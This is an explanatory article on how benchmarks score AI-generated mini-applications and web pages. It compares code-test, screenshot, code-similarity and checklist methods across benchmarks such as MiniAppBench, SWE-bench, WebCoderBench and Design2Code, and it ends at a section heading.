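# Benchmarks for AI-generated mini-applications and small web apps

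## Mini-applications, code benchmarks and why an application is harder to score

A mini-application is a small interactive program that a language model writes on request and that runs in a web browser. Someone asks for a loan calculator, a pendulum simulation or a card game, and the model returns code, often as a single HTML file, that the person can open and use at once. A benchmark for mini-applications gives several models the same requests and scores the programs they return, which are called generated applications. A task is one request together with the material for scoring the answer.

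*MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the mini-application as a new kind of reply. A chatbot that answers only in text can explain Newton's laws, but it cannot keep a record of someone's diet as a small program can. The program also has to respect facts that the user did not state, such as that a week has seven days. One model, asked for a simulator of choices over one week, produced one that ended after five days.

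### A to-do list as the running example

Suppose the request is for a to-do list with a filter and a counter. TodoMVC, a project in which programmers write the same to-do list in different JavaScript frameworks for comparison, has a specification for exactly this. The user types an item into a field and presses Enter to add it to the list. A checkbox marks an item as complete. The counter shows how many items remain, with the right plural ("2 items left", "1 item left"), and the filter offers three views: All, Active and Completed. These parts affect one another. For example, if the user ticks an item in the Active view, the item must disappear from that view.

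The list's state at any moment is which items exist, which of them are ticked, and which filter is on. A user's action moves the list to another state. Three items, each ticked or not, and three filters already give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 states, before anyone edits or deletes anything.

The page uses three languages. HTML supplies its parts, here the text field, the list, the checkboxes and the filter buttons. CSS sets how the parts look and where they sit. JavaScript supplies the behaviour, such as working out the new count when the user ticks a checkbox. According to *The Document Object Model*, a Kansas State University textbook chapter, the browser reads the HTML and builds a tree of page elements, attaches the CSS rules to the tree's nodes, and then runs the JavaScript, which may change the tree. This live tree is the Document Object Model, or DOM.

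A node can also have an event handler. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a page on a reference site for web developers, describes this as code that runs when an event such as a click occurs. When the user ticks "buy milk", the handler on that checkbox changes the counter's text from "3 items left" to "2 items left", and the browser redraws it. The HTML file doesn't change, so to find out what the list does, someone has to use it and then look at the DOM or the screen.

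Playwright, a browser-automation library from Microsoft, can test an application by opening a page in a real browser, finding an element, acting on it and checking the outcome. Microsoft's *test_counter.py*, an example test, runs against a copy of the TodoMVC list. It finds the element with the class name "new-todo", types an item, presses Enter and checks that the element with the class name "todo-count" contains "1". Then it adds a second item and checks for "2". *Auto-waiting*, a page of Playwright's documentation, says that before clicking, the library waits until exactly one element matches and that element is visible, no longer moving, enabled and not covered by anything else. If this takes too long, the click fails with an error.

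### How code benchmarks score a program

Years before anyone benchmarked mini-applications, code benchmarks had settled on running a program and checking whether its answers were right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, explains why. Researchers had mostly scored a model's code by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution. But two programs can do the same thing and share few lines, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often had higher overlap scores than correct ones.

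HumanEval relies on unit tests, which call one piece of code with a known input and compare the result with the expected output. Each of its 164 Python problems gives the model a function's name and inputs and a short description. One problem asks for a function `incr_list` that adds one to every number in a list, so a test can call it with [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [2, 3, 4]. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the public code on which they trained their models already contained solutions to many existing problems.

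A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. HumanEval's measure, pass@k, takes account of this: it is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Drawing just k programs per problem would give a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

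for each problem, then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. Say a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. There are ten ways to pick two programs out of five, and three of these picks contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For a single attempt, pass@1 is simply 2/5, or 0.4. A tempting shortcut is to take the failure rate of 0.6, square it and subtract the result from 1. That gives 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.

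MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, appeared a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write 974 short Python tasks, each with a reference solution and three tests. The model's prompt includes the tests, which show the required function name. Even tasks this short were sometimes ambiguous. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without making clear which squares to count. Austin and colleagues later edited and pruned part of the set, leaving 426 questions that they had checked by hand.

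Models may also have seen a benchmark's answers during training. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by collecting new problems from programming contests and tagging each with its release date. It can then score a model only on problems released after its training data ended. A program has to pass hidden tests, about 17 per problem.

*SWE-bench* extended code benchmarks from single functions to whole software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported issue and came with tests. The model receives the issue and the full codebase and must produce a patch, which is a list of edits to the code. The patch is then run against the project's own tests. At least one of these failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it, and a median of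 51 further tests check that existing behavior still works. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists many successors, including SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds visual information for bugs in user interfaces.

### Why the method does not carry over

In all four benchmarks, the test writers knew in advance the function's name, its inputs and the required outputs. A request for a to-do list specifies none of these. One model may put a checkbox beside each item, while another uses a button labelled "Done". The filter may be three buttons or a drop-down menu, and the counter may read "2 items left" or "2 remaining". All of these satisfy the request, but Microsoft's counter test would reject nearly all of them because it looks for two class names that nothing in the request would lead a model to use.

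Playwright's *Best Practices* advises developers to find elements by what a user sees, such as the label on a button, because class names and page structure change easily. This is good advice for a team testing its own product, but it helps much less with fifty to-do apps from fifty models, because the labels differ too.

One solution is to prescribe the names. TodoMVC does this with a common template, so a single script could in principle test every version. *WebApp1K* (Cui, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 small web-development problems, goes further and includes the tests in the prompt. The test for commenting on a blog post looks for a field with the hint "Add a comment", a button that reads "Submit" and the message "Comment added successfully". No model could guess all three, so Cui instructs it to write a file that passes the tests provided. This makes scoring exact again, but the model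 now works from a precise specification in code, so its score no longer depends on whether it can understand a loosely worded request.

Tests can also reject correct solutions to tasks that don't involve an interface. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that experts had already screened. It describes an audit of 138 of those tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, so the percentage does not apply to the whole subset. Still, the 49 faulty tasks are almost a tenth of the 500, and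 they were bug fixes in existing code, which can vary far less than new applications can.

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out contest questions that accept several correct answers. An application benchmark with that rule would have almost no tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that mini-applications with different structures, interaction patterns and designs can serve the same intent, and that there is often no single correct solution to compare against.

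The order of actions varies too. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) introduces *WebIGBench*, which compares a generated page with one recorded sequence of actions. Its matching step allows actions out of order, but properly modeling equivalent routes through a page remains future work.

Fixed names would still leave two difficulties. First, a unit test compares values, and no function returns a value for whether a page looks right. Second, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of code generation from visual material, that an interface has to be correct across a set of states, not just in a single view. Some faults show up only after the third or fourth click.

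### Functionality, layout and interaction

A single score for an application tends to mix functionality, layout and interaction, but it helps to separate them. Functionality is whether each requested feature gives the right result. Layout is whether the page is legible and its parts are in the right places. Interaction is whether the application responds correctly as the user moves from one state to the next.

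The to-do list can fail on functionality, layout or interaction alone. A functionality fault might make the counter include completed items, so that it still shows "3 items left" after the user ticks one of three. A layout fault might let the text of a long item run out of its box and cover the counter. The user could not read the number, but a script that checks the DOM would not detect the fault, because the DOM still contains "2 items left". With an interaction fault, the counter might be correct and each filter might show the right items when clicked, but an item ticked in the Active view stays on the screen until the user next clicks a filter. Each feature would pass its own test, because the fault appears only when the user completes an item while that filter is active.

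Benchmark results support this distinction. Zhao and colleagues cite IWR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which models rebuild an interactive page from a video. Models could reach 64.25% on visual fidelity but only 24.39% on interactive function. The two scores measure different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful as a number, but a reader who saw only the visual score would have badly misjudged those pages. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) found the same pattern in web applications built from scientific papers. Models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but struggled to make them behave coherently. The study left out some leading models, including Claude, for budget reasons, so the finding may not hold for the most capable models.

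### What each scoring method observes

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier benchmarks by whether and how they run the application. This matters because a broken button on the first page can make every later feature unreachable even when the code for those features is intact, and a method that only reads the code will give credit for all of them.

The table below orders the methods by how much of the running program they examine, from least to most. A browser agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and reading the page. A checklist is a list of written requirements, each of which the application either meets or does not.

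| Method | What it observes | The three faulty to-do lists |
|---|---|---|
| One screenshot, sometimes with the source code | The opening view, and code that never runs | The list opens empty, so the picture shows none of the faults; a reader of the code may spot the wrong count |
| Scripted tests | The DOM, and sometimes screenshots, along a path fixed in advance | Catches the wrong count, and the item that stays in view if the script ticks it under the Active filter |
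| Browser agent with a checklist | The states the agent reaches while it checks each requirement | Catches the faults that the checklist covers |
| Free exploration, with scoring afterwards | Whatever states the agent comes across | Can catch all three, if the agent happens to type a long item and to tick one in the Active view |
| Human votes | Two running applications, as a person uses and sees them | Can catch all three, but the vote records a preference and not the fault behind it |

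Every row except scripted tests and human votes typically requires a judge, usually another language model, to turn the evidence into a score. Browser agents add another uncertainty. Liu and colleagues point out that when an agent reports that the filter does not work, the application may lack a working filter, or the agent may have failed to find it.

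## Where the tasks come from and what the model must deliver

Application benchmarks differ in who wrote the requests, how detailed the requests are, and what the model must deliver. All three affect the score, whatever the scoring method.

### From tens of millions of requests to 500 tasks

For MiniAppBench, Zhang and colleagues started from tens of millions of requests that people had typed into a production app. They took a sample and removed incoherent entries and follow-ups from longer conversations, which left 3,234 candidates. Three language models then judged each candidate, and those that all three rejected were removed, leaving 1,521. Human experts cut these to 1,123, which became the seeds of the benchmark.

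The benchmark included only requests that needed their own interaction logic, such as a draggable diagram, an undo function or the scoring rules of a game. Zhang and colleagues excluded anything that a standard template for adding, editing and deleting records could handle, giving a notes page as an example. They would probably also exclude a plain to-do list, so the benchmark leaves out a very ordinary kind of small application.

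A language model then wrote variants of the seeds with different scenarios, settings and ways of interacting, which brought the pool to 1,974 tasks. Zhang and colleagues picked the final 500 to balance difficulty and subject: 187 tasks in science, 121 in games, 57 in tools, 56 in visualization, 47 in the humanities and 32 in lifestyle. They gave games a smaller share than games have in actual user demand.

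Only 77 of the 500 tasks (15.4%) come directly from users, and the other 423 are variants written by the model. If all the user-written seeds were still in the pool of 1,974, they made up 57% of it, so the final selection strongly favored variants. One likely reason is that the variants were meant to widen the range of difficulty, and 70% of the selected tasks are medium or hard.

Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark as built on real user queries. This is true mainly of its topics, since each variant keeps the subject and intent of a seed. The tasks don't show how often people ask for each kind of application, how hard a typical request is, or how people phrase what they want.

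### Rules that nobody states

Each request also had to involve a rule about how the world works that a program can implement in an offline browser. The user usually leaves this rule unstated, as with the seven-day week, which one model cut to five days.

Free fall is a subtler case. In one illustration, a user asks for an application that shows universal gravitation, and the program drops an apple. In every frame, it updates the apple's position $y$ with

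$$y \leftarrow y + g \cdot dt$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $dt$ is the time since the last frame. This treats an acceleration as if it were a speed. After $t$ seconds the apple has fallen $gt$, when it should have fallen $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. A correct program would also keep track of the apple's velocity, increase it by $g \cdot dt$ in each frame, and use it to move the apple. Either way the apple drops and lands, so a casual viewer could easily miss the mistake.

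Tasks about free fall or the calendar have definite right answers, but the rule behind a role-playing toy or a lesson on cultural history is harder to define. For those tasks, the benchmark depends more on how the language model that drafted the scoring notes interpreted the rule.

### Requests as people type them

Other benchmarks stay closer to what users wrote. WebCraftBench, built by Liu and colleagues at Tencent, uses 369 requests from traffic on the company's internal copy of Code Arena, a site where people choose between applications built by two models. The median request is 105 characters long, but the mean is 601 because a few users pasted in long specifications, one of them 37,903 characters. Annotators rated 135 requests as clear, 134 as intermediate and 100 as vague, so 63.4% are not fully specified.

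*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark with the same first author, sampled 5,000 requests from one week of traffic on an industrial partner's chatbot service and kept 1,572. Only 5% of the WebCoderBench requests are vague, against 27% in WebCraftBench, which later adopted the same clarity labels. Part of the gap may come from editing. When a user had refined a request over several messages, experts merged them into one request, which contains details that the opening message lacked.

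*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of source. Of its 1,000 requests, 514 come from users of a web-development product and from public evaluation channels. Crowd workers playing the part of users wrote the other 486, guided by a list of 54 application types. The crowd workers' requests cover types that users rarely ask for, and models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A third of all the requests are in Chinese, a third in English, and a third in French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Korean or Portuguese. This balance makes languages easier to compare, but it no longer resembles the original traffic, which was mostly Chinese and English.

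### What rewriting does to a request

MiniAppBench rewrites all its requests, including the seeds, to make them self-contained and explicit. One finished task is to build a timeline editor where users can add points, drag them, set their colors and labels, zoom, and export the result as an image. If the request were only "make me a timeline tool", the model would have to infer that users might want to drag points and export the result. The rewritten request lists these features, so the model only has to build them.

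Zhang and colleagues do this on purpose, to measure whether a model can build an application separately from whether it can interpret an unclear request. This separation is reasonable, and explicit requests are easier to score. But a high score on such tasks is weak evidence of how a model would handle most of the requests in WebCraftBench.

Averaged over all models in WebCoderBench, vague requests scored slightly above the overall average and clear ones almost exactly at it, which suggests that rewriting requests to make them clearer doesn't make the tasks easier. Liu and colleagues explain that a clear request imposes strict constraints that a model can violate, while a vague one leaves it free. The sample of vague requests is small, at 78. If the explanation is right, the higher score doesn't mean that users who made vague requests got what they wanted, because the scoring could only check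 what they had said.

### One file, a project or a copy

The simplest deliverable is a single HTML file. MiniAppBench requires one that runs without a network connection, a server or a build step, so any browser can open it.

Cookie-Bench asks for such a file too, but it also has models build each application in React, a JavaScript framework for assembling pages from reusable components. A React project has many files, which a build tool must turn into something a browser can run. For the HTML version, the model sees only the request and replies once. For the React version, it works in a generation harness, software that lets it edit files, run the build, search the web and generate images.

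Projects can also fail in ways a single file usually doesn't. Yang and colleagues found 12 React errors in which the code tried to load icons that don't exist. In WebCraftBench, every model builds through a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Nine of the 369 applications from Claude Opus 5 could not be deployed because of problems such as missing files or a wrongly declared port.

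In an older family of benchmarks, the model has to rebuild an existing page from a screenshot or, in IWR-Bench, a video. The original page can serve as a reference implementation to compare the output with. However, the model has far fewer decisions to make, and a screenshot doesn't show how the page behaves. Some users also want copies. In WebCoderBench, 123 requests come with images, and in 95 of them the image is an example to follow.

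### A conversation with repeated changes

People who build an application with a chatbot usually make more than one request. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) test models on ten in a row. They chose 100 real websites and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a sequence of ten goals for each, with tests for every goal. Human annotators then checked the tests and edited almost three-quarters of them. In one sequence, the first goal is a personal blog with a comment section. Later goals include adding a "Like" button to each comment and changing the fonts, and the last is restyling the subscription form.

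At each turn, another language model plays the user and adapts the next goal to the current site, so the model being tested doesn't see the original goals directly. For example, "the submit button" might become "the submit button on the right" if the page has two. A second version of the benchmark gives the same instructions as sketches and annotated screenshots.

The main finding concerns forgetting: models often break earlier features when they add new ones. Let $P_s(t)$ be the number of turn $t$'s tests that the site passes after turn $s$. The forgetting rate is

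$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{9} P_{10}(t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{9} P_t(t)}$$

The denominator is the number of tests passed just after each feature was requested, and the numerator is the number of tests for those same features that the final site passes. If the denominator is 30 and the numerator is 24, the forgetting rate is 1 − 24/30, or 20%.

The 20 models had forgetting rates from about 4% to 47%. GPT-4o had a rate of 21.4% with text instructions and passed 56.0% of all tests at the end. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 4.5% and passed 75.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

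A model can have a low forgetting rate because it built little that could later break. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had a forgetting rate of only 5.8% but passed just 18.2% of the tests. The rate is also a net figure, so late repairs can offset late breakages and even make it negative.

Much of the forgetting seems avoidable. Wu and colleagues had a browser agent check the site against all earlier instructions after each turn, and the model then rewrote its code using the agent's criticism. This lowered GPT-4o's forgetting rate to 0.4%, while simply repeating the old instructions lowered it to 6.3%.

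FronTalk also shows a case where vagueness hurts performance. When the simulated user volunteered no details and only answered questions, GPT-4o's pass rate dropped from 56.0% to 23.9%. It was 16.4% when the user stated minimal requirements and otherwise only chose among options. Some of this drop may come from the fixed number of turns, since turns used for questions leave fewer for building. Still, the contrast with WebCoderBench makes sense, because FronTalk's tests check a detailed goal that the user has in mind and WebCoderBench has no such goal.

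| Benchmark | Size | Source of the requests | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniAppBench | 500 tasks | 77 from users, 423 model-written variants | One HTML file |
| WebCraftBench | 369 tasks | Production traffic | A web project built through a coding agent |
| WebCoderBench | 1,572 tasks | One week of production traffic | HTML without a framework |
| Cookie-Bench | 1,000 tasks | 514 from users, 486 from crowd workers | One HTML file, and separately a React project |
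| FronTalk | 100 conversations of ten turns | Model-written, based on real websites | A website revised at each turn |

### How a task gets its difficulty label

MiniAppBench labels a task as easy, medium or hard by how often a set of baseline models passed it. The 16 models in the main experiment then averaged 34.05% on easy tasks, 13.89% on medium ones and 4.34% on hard ones, and Zhang and colleagues say that this pattern validates the labels. This argument is circular, because the hard tasks are the ones the baseline models failed, and any models that resemble the baselines should fail them too.

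Models released later are a better check on the difficulty labels, and the benchmark's project page lists four of them. Three did best on easy tasks and worst on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, passed 76.19% of easy tasks, 64.29% of medium ones and 44.59% of hard ones. The fourth, GLM-5, passed about the same share of easy tasks (68.71%) as medium ones (68.88%), but only 46.50% of hard ones. The hard label seems to hold for models other than those used to assign it, while the distinction between easy and medium is less reliable.

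Cookie-Bench avoids this circularity by rating the request itself. It grades six aspects, including functional logic, visual design and simulation, and uses the highest grade as the overall label. A one-page game with realistic gravity and friction can therefore be rated hard for its physics alone. Labels of this kind measure how much there is to build, but they don't predict scores very well. On Cookie-Bench, models did best on the medium tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the easy requests giving too little detail about what the user wants. On WebCoderBench, which grades requests by the complexity of the application, models scored highest at the most complex level. Liu and colleagues suggest that long, detailed requests help a model plan the page.

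### Public and hidden tasks

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, but models may then be trained on them. MiniAppBench tries to balance the two by publishing only some of its scoring notes. According to its *MiniApp Leaderboard*, the notes for 100 tasks are public, and those for the 400 tasks used for the leaderboard are secret. The requests themselves can't be secret, because entrants run their own models on them and upload the resulting HTML files. Entrants could train a model on the requests or repair the files by hand, so the organizers may ask for access to the model to reproduce the results.

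WebCraftBench and WebCoderBench keep their requests private to protect confidential data and prevent leaks, so readers cannot check the tasks themselves. Outsiders can look up the faulty tests that OpenAI described in SWE-bench Verified, but they cannot examine the 5,088 requirements that WebCraftBench uses to score applications. Independent checks of WebCraftBench matter more because Tencent's own Hy4 preview ranks fifth among its 17 models. Liu and colleagues plan to publish a separate batch of requests for WebCoderBench, which others could use to test whether the findings hold.

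## Scoring appearance from a single screenshot and the source code

The easiest way to score a generated page is to open it once, take a screenshot, and compare the screenshot or the source code with that of a correct page. This works for tasks that ask for a copy of an existing page. Open-ended requests have no original to compare with, so benchmarks that score them from a screenshot or code rely on fixed rules and model judges.

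### Comparing a copy with its original

For *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 128,000 real web pages, filtered them automatically and chose 484 by hand. The model receives a screenshot of each page and writes the HTML and CSS. Si and colleagues score the result by comparing its screenshot with the original, since a small change in the code can ruin a page's appearance.

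A text detector finds the blocks of text in both screenshots, and an algorithm pairs the blocks whose texts are most alike. Four scores follow from the pairs:

- Block match is the area of all paired blocks, counted in both pages, divided by the area of all blocks. If a copy of the to-do list leaves out filter buttons that make up a tenth of the text area and is otherwise the same, it scores (90 + 90) / (90 + 90 + 10), or about 95%.
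- Text similarity is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by their total number of characters. A counter that reads "3 items left" instead of "2 items left" still gets 22/24, or 92%.
- Position similarity is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the blocks' centers as fractions of the page's width and height.
- Color similarity uses a standard formula for how different two colors look to people. It covers only the color of the text.

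A fifth score compares the screenshots as wholes. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. As *UICopilot* (2025) explains, the similarity of two pictures is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

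CLIP similarity compares the vectors that the CLIP model produces for screenshots of the generated page and the original, and it equals 1 if the vectors point the same way. The score is high when the two pages have the same general look and subject, but it reflects little of the detail. Design2Code paints over the text before computing the score, so the wording doesn't affect it at all.

CLIP scores also stay high for very poor copies. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o had a block match of 93.0% and a CLIP score of 90.4. With one prompting method, the small model Idefics2-8B had a block match of only 12.3% but a CLIP score of 78.4. Block match can be high for poor copies too. According to *DOne* (2026), an earlier method, DCGen, achieved competitive block-match scores by putting generic placeholders in the right places, but its color score was below 0.07 out of 1.

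Si and colleagues also asked people which of two copies was closer to the original. A formula combining the five scores correctly predicted 79.9% of the choices that were not used to fit it. Text similarity had a negative weight in the formula, which suggests that people look at layout and color and hardly check the wording. Because wording matters on a real page, Si and colleagues advise against treating human preference as the only standard.

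### A shifted line and a dead button

Another common measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, works on pixels. It compares small windows at the same place in both pictures and averages the results. For two windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance (how much the brightness varies) and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM rewards having the same light and dark patterns in exactly the same places.

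Suppose the to-do list has a black line one pixel thick under each item, and a copy draws each line one pixel lower. We can compare the two pictures in a window of 8 × 8 pixels that contains both positions of one line, with white as 1 and black as 0. An eighth of the pixels are black in each picture, so the average is 0.875 and the variance is 0.109. But the two lines don't overlap, so the covariance is −0.016 and SSIM is about −0.14, where a perfect match would give 1. A copy with no line would score higher in this window, at about 0.01, even though no user would notice the shift.

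A header that is ten pixels too tall shifts everything below it and lowers the score of every window there that contains text, though blank areas still match perfectly and soften the effect on the page's average. Design2Code's position score penalizes such shifts less. On a page 1,000 pixels high, a block that sits ten pixels too low still gets 0.99.

If the copy's screenshot matches the original's pixel for pixel, SSIM, CLIP similarity and all four block scores are perfect, even if nothing happens when the user clicks the "Completed" filter.

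### Adding the code to the comparison

*FullFront* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) compares code as well as screenshots. In each of its 700 coding tasks, the model rebuilds a page from a screenshot or a written description, improves a draft, or adds an interaction such as a drop-down menu. GPT-4o wrote the first version of each reference page from a screenshot of a real site, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made it more elaborate.

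FullFront's Code Score compares the model's HTML and CSS with the reference. The order of the page's tags counts for 25%, form elements for 25%, wording for 20%, images for 20% and text style for 10%. None of these parts covers what the JavaScript does, so the broken filter button would again not lower the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the screenshot from 0 to 10 on ten aspects, such as alignment and color.

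Sun and colleagues tested these scores on correct pages built differently from the reference. They rewrote 50 reference pages using other layout techniques, aiming to keep the appearance the same, and made 50 broken versions with missing containers or altered text.

| | Code Score (0–1) | Judge's visual score (0–10) | CLIP similarity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference page | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
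| Valid rewrite | 0.952 | 9.27 | 0.969 |
| Broken version | 0.727 | 6.84 | 0.846 |

All three measures separate broken pages from valid ones. However, CLIP compares only pictures, so its drop from 1.00 to 0.969 means that some of the rewrites looked different. Part of the penalty on "valid" rewrites may be justified.

The table also helps interpret models' results. When rebuilding pages from screenshots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a Code Score of 0.64, lower than that of the deliberately broken pages, but a visual score of 8.93. Its pages looked right but used different code, so a low Code Score alone is not evidence of a bad page. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 had a Code Score of 0.86 and a visual score of 9.31, while GPT-5.5 had 0.83 and 9.56. Both visual scores are above the valid rewrites' 9.27. The samples differ, but the visual score seems close to saturation on this task.

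Similarity scores also count a copy's improvements on the original as errors. Five people compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pages with the original sites and found the model's page more attractive in 80.0% of comparisons and more effective at conveying information in 62.8%. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, people judged GPT-4V's copy to be better designed than the original in 64% of cases.

*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds frameworks, editing and repair. Of its 900 tasks, 430 are to build a page from a screenshot, 359 to change an existing page, and 111 to repair a visible fault such as overlapping text. Models work in plain HTML or in React, Vue or Angular, which need a build step. The table gives the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, on building pages from screenshots. The last column is the CLIP similarity divided by the share of pages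 that compiled.

| Framework | Pages that compiled | CLIP similarity | CLIP divided by share compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| React | 95% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Vue | 97% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Angular | 69% | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with Angular, both in compiling and in visual accuracy. Judging by the last column, compiling seems to be the main problem. Pages that fail to compile may count as zero, which would explain why the weakest model's CLIP scores fall along with its compile rates. If so, the Angular pages that did compile looked about as good as the others.

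For changes to an existing page, Xiao and colleagues compare which parts of the code the model and the reference edited. Claude's React edits scored 0.56 out of 1 for overlap with the reference edits, but GPT-4o as judge gave them 8.2 out of 10, and human checks supported this judge's scores in 95.5% of cases. Given the judge's scores, many of these edits may have been correct changes made in a different place, although Xiao and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a failure to find the right code to change.

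### Scoring a page that has no original

WebCoderBench (Liu et al.) applies this kind of scoring to open requests. It rates each app on 24 metrics in nine groups, instead of comparing it with an original page. Each metric is scored from 0 to 100, most by fixed rules and the rest by language models.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Correctness, good practice, error handling, errors on loading, syntax | 12.0% |
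| Visual quality | Overall impression, consistent components, icons and layout, blank space, color harmony | 9.0% |
| Content quality | Wording, media, placeholder images, broken links to resources | 12.1% |
| Performance | Speed of loading and drawing the page | 11.5% |
| Accessibility | Use by disabled people, in different browsers and on phones | 9.9% |
| Maintainability | Repeated code, comments | 9.6% |
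| Functional alignment | Features the user asked for | 13.8% |
| Visual alignment | Look the user asked for | 9.7% |
| Content alignment | Content the user asked for | 12.5% |

The three alignment metrics use checklists that language models drafted and people corrected. One request is for a minimalist Pomodoro timer that plays a sound when time is up. Its functional checklist has five items: set the duration, start, pause, reset, and play the sound. GPT-5 judges from the code whether the application meets them. Reading the code might reveal that a button has no handler, which a screenshot can't show, but nobody runs the timer to check whether it counts down correctly.

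The other metrics apply to every application, whatever the request. Some use standard developers' tools, such as Google's Lighthouse, which audits a page for known bad practices, and linters, which search code for errors without running it. These tools can find problems that don't show in a screenshot and that a casual user wouldn't notice. For example, an accessibility checker can detect a form field with no label for a blind person's screen reader to read out.

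Some of the rules work poorly for small applications. To score errors on loading, Liu and colleagues count the errors per thousand lines of code, multiply by 20 and subtract the result from 100. One error in a 1,000-line file gives a score of 80, while the same error in a 200-line file gives 0. Another rule lowers the score as the largest blank rectangle on the page grows. If the minimalist timer left three-quarters of the screen blank in one rectangle, it would score 50 on this metric, even though the user asked for a minimalist design.

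The weights come from a survey at Liu and colleagues' industrial partner. Liu and colleagues kept only the 141 of 899 respondents who took more than two minutes. Each person ranked the nine groups and then the metrics within each group, with more points for higher ranks. A group's weight is its share of all the points. This method keeps the weights close together. The published figures imply eight points for first place and none for last, so even a group that everyone ranked first would get only 8/36 of the weight, or 22%. Functional alignment has the highest weight, 13.8%, which is less than performance and maintainability combined.

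Liu and colleagues combine the metrics by converting each score to standard deviations from the average and taking a weighted sum. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort came first of 12 models and two agents, at 0.138 standard deviations above average. GLM-4.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was second at 0.118 above, and GPT-4o was last at 0.387 below. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. No model was best on every metric, and scores were much lower on requests that included images than on text-only ones.

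The ranking depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5-Codex beat GLM-4.5 on all three alignment groups, so by this measure it was better at giving users what they asked for. But GPT-5-Codex finished ninth, mainly because of its maintainability score, which covers only repeated code and comments. The ranking is therefore of little use to someone who wants a working timer and will never read its code.

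Liu and colleagues describe the weights as aligned with human preferences, but the survey asked employees how important each metric was in the abstract and did not have them choose between applications. The respondents included 39 operations staff, 22 legal staff and only two designers. To check that the metrics worked as intended, the team inspected 50 results for each rule-based metric and ran each model-judged metric three times on 50 requests. Scores varied less between repeated runs than between models. The scores are therefore repeatable, but this does not show that people prefer the applications with higher scores.

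### How far appearance can stand in for function

These methods are well suited to comparing the layout of many pages. Running all of DesignBench costs about $52 per model, and SSIM and CLIP give the same result every time. These methods can also rank models in roughly the same order as people do. For ten models in FullFront, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.94 for the judge's visual score and 0.89 for CLIP, where 1 means the same order. Those models ranged from very weak to strong, which made them easier to rank. On a second set of pages, with six models working from written descriptions, CLIP's correlation dropped to 0.31.

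Appearance scores are a much less reliable guide to whether a page works, as the IWR-Bench scores suggested. In FullFront's interaction tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest visual score, 9.18, but only 78% of its interactions worked. OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower visual score, 8.84, but 93% of its interactions worked.

Those tasks involve a single click or hover. WebIGBench's sequences are longer, averaging more than eight actions per page, and the gap is wider. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* reports CLIP similarities of 0.71 to 0.79 for the top models working from screenshots, but success rates of 0.23 to 0.52.

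## Tests and interactions scripted in advance

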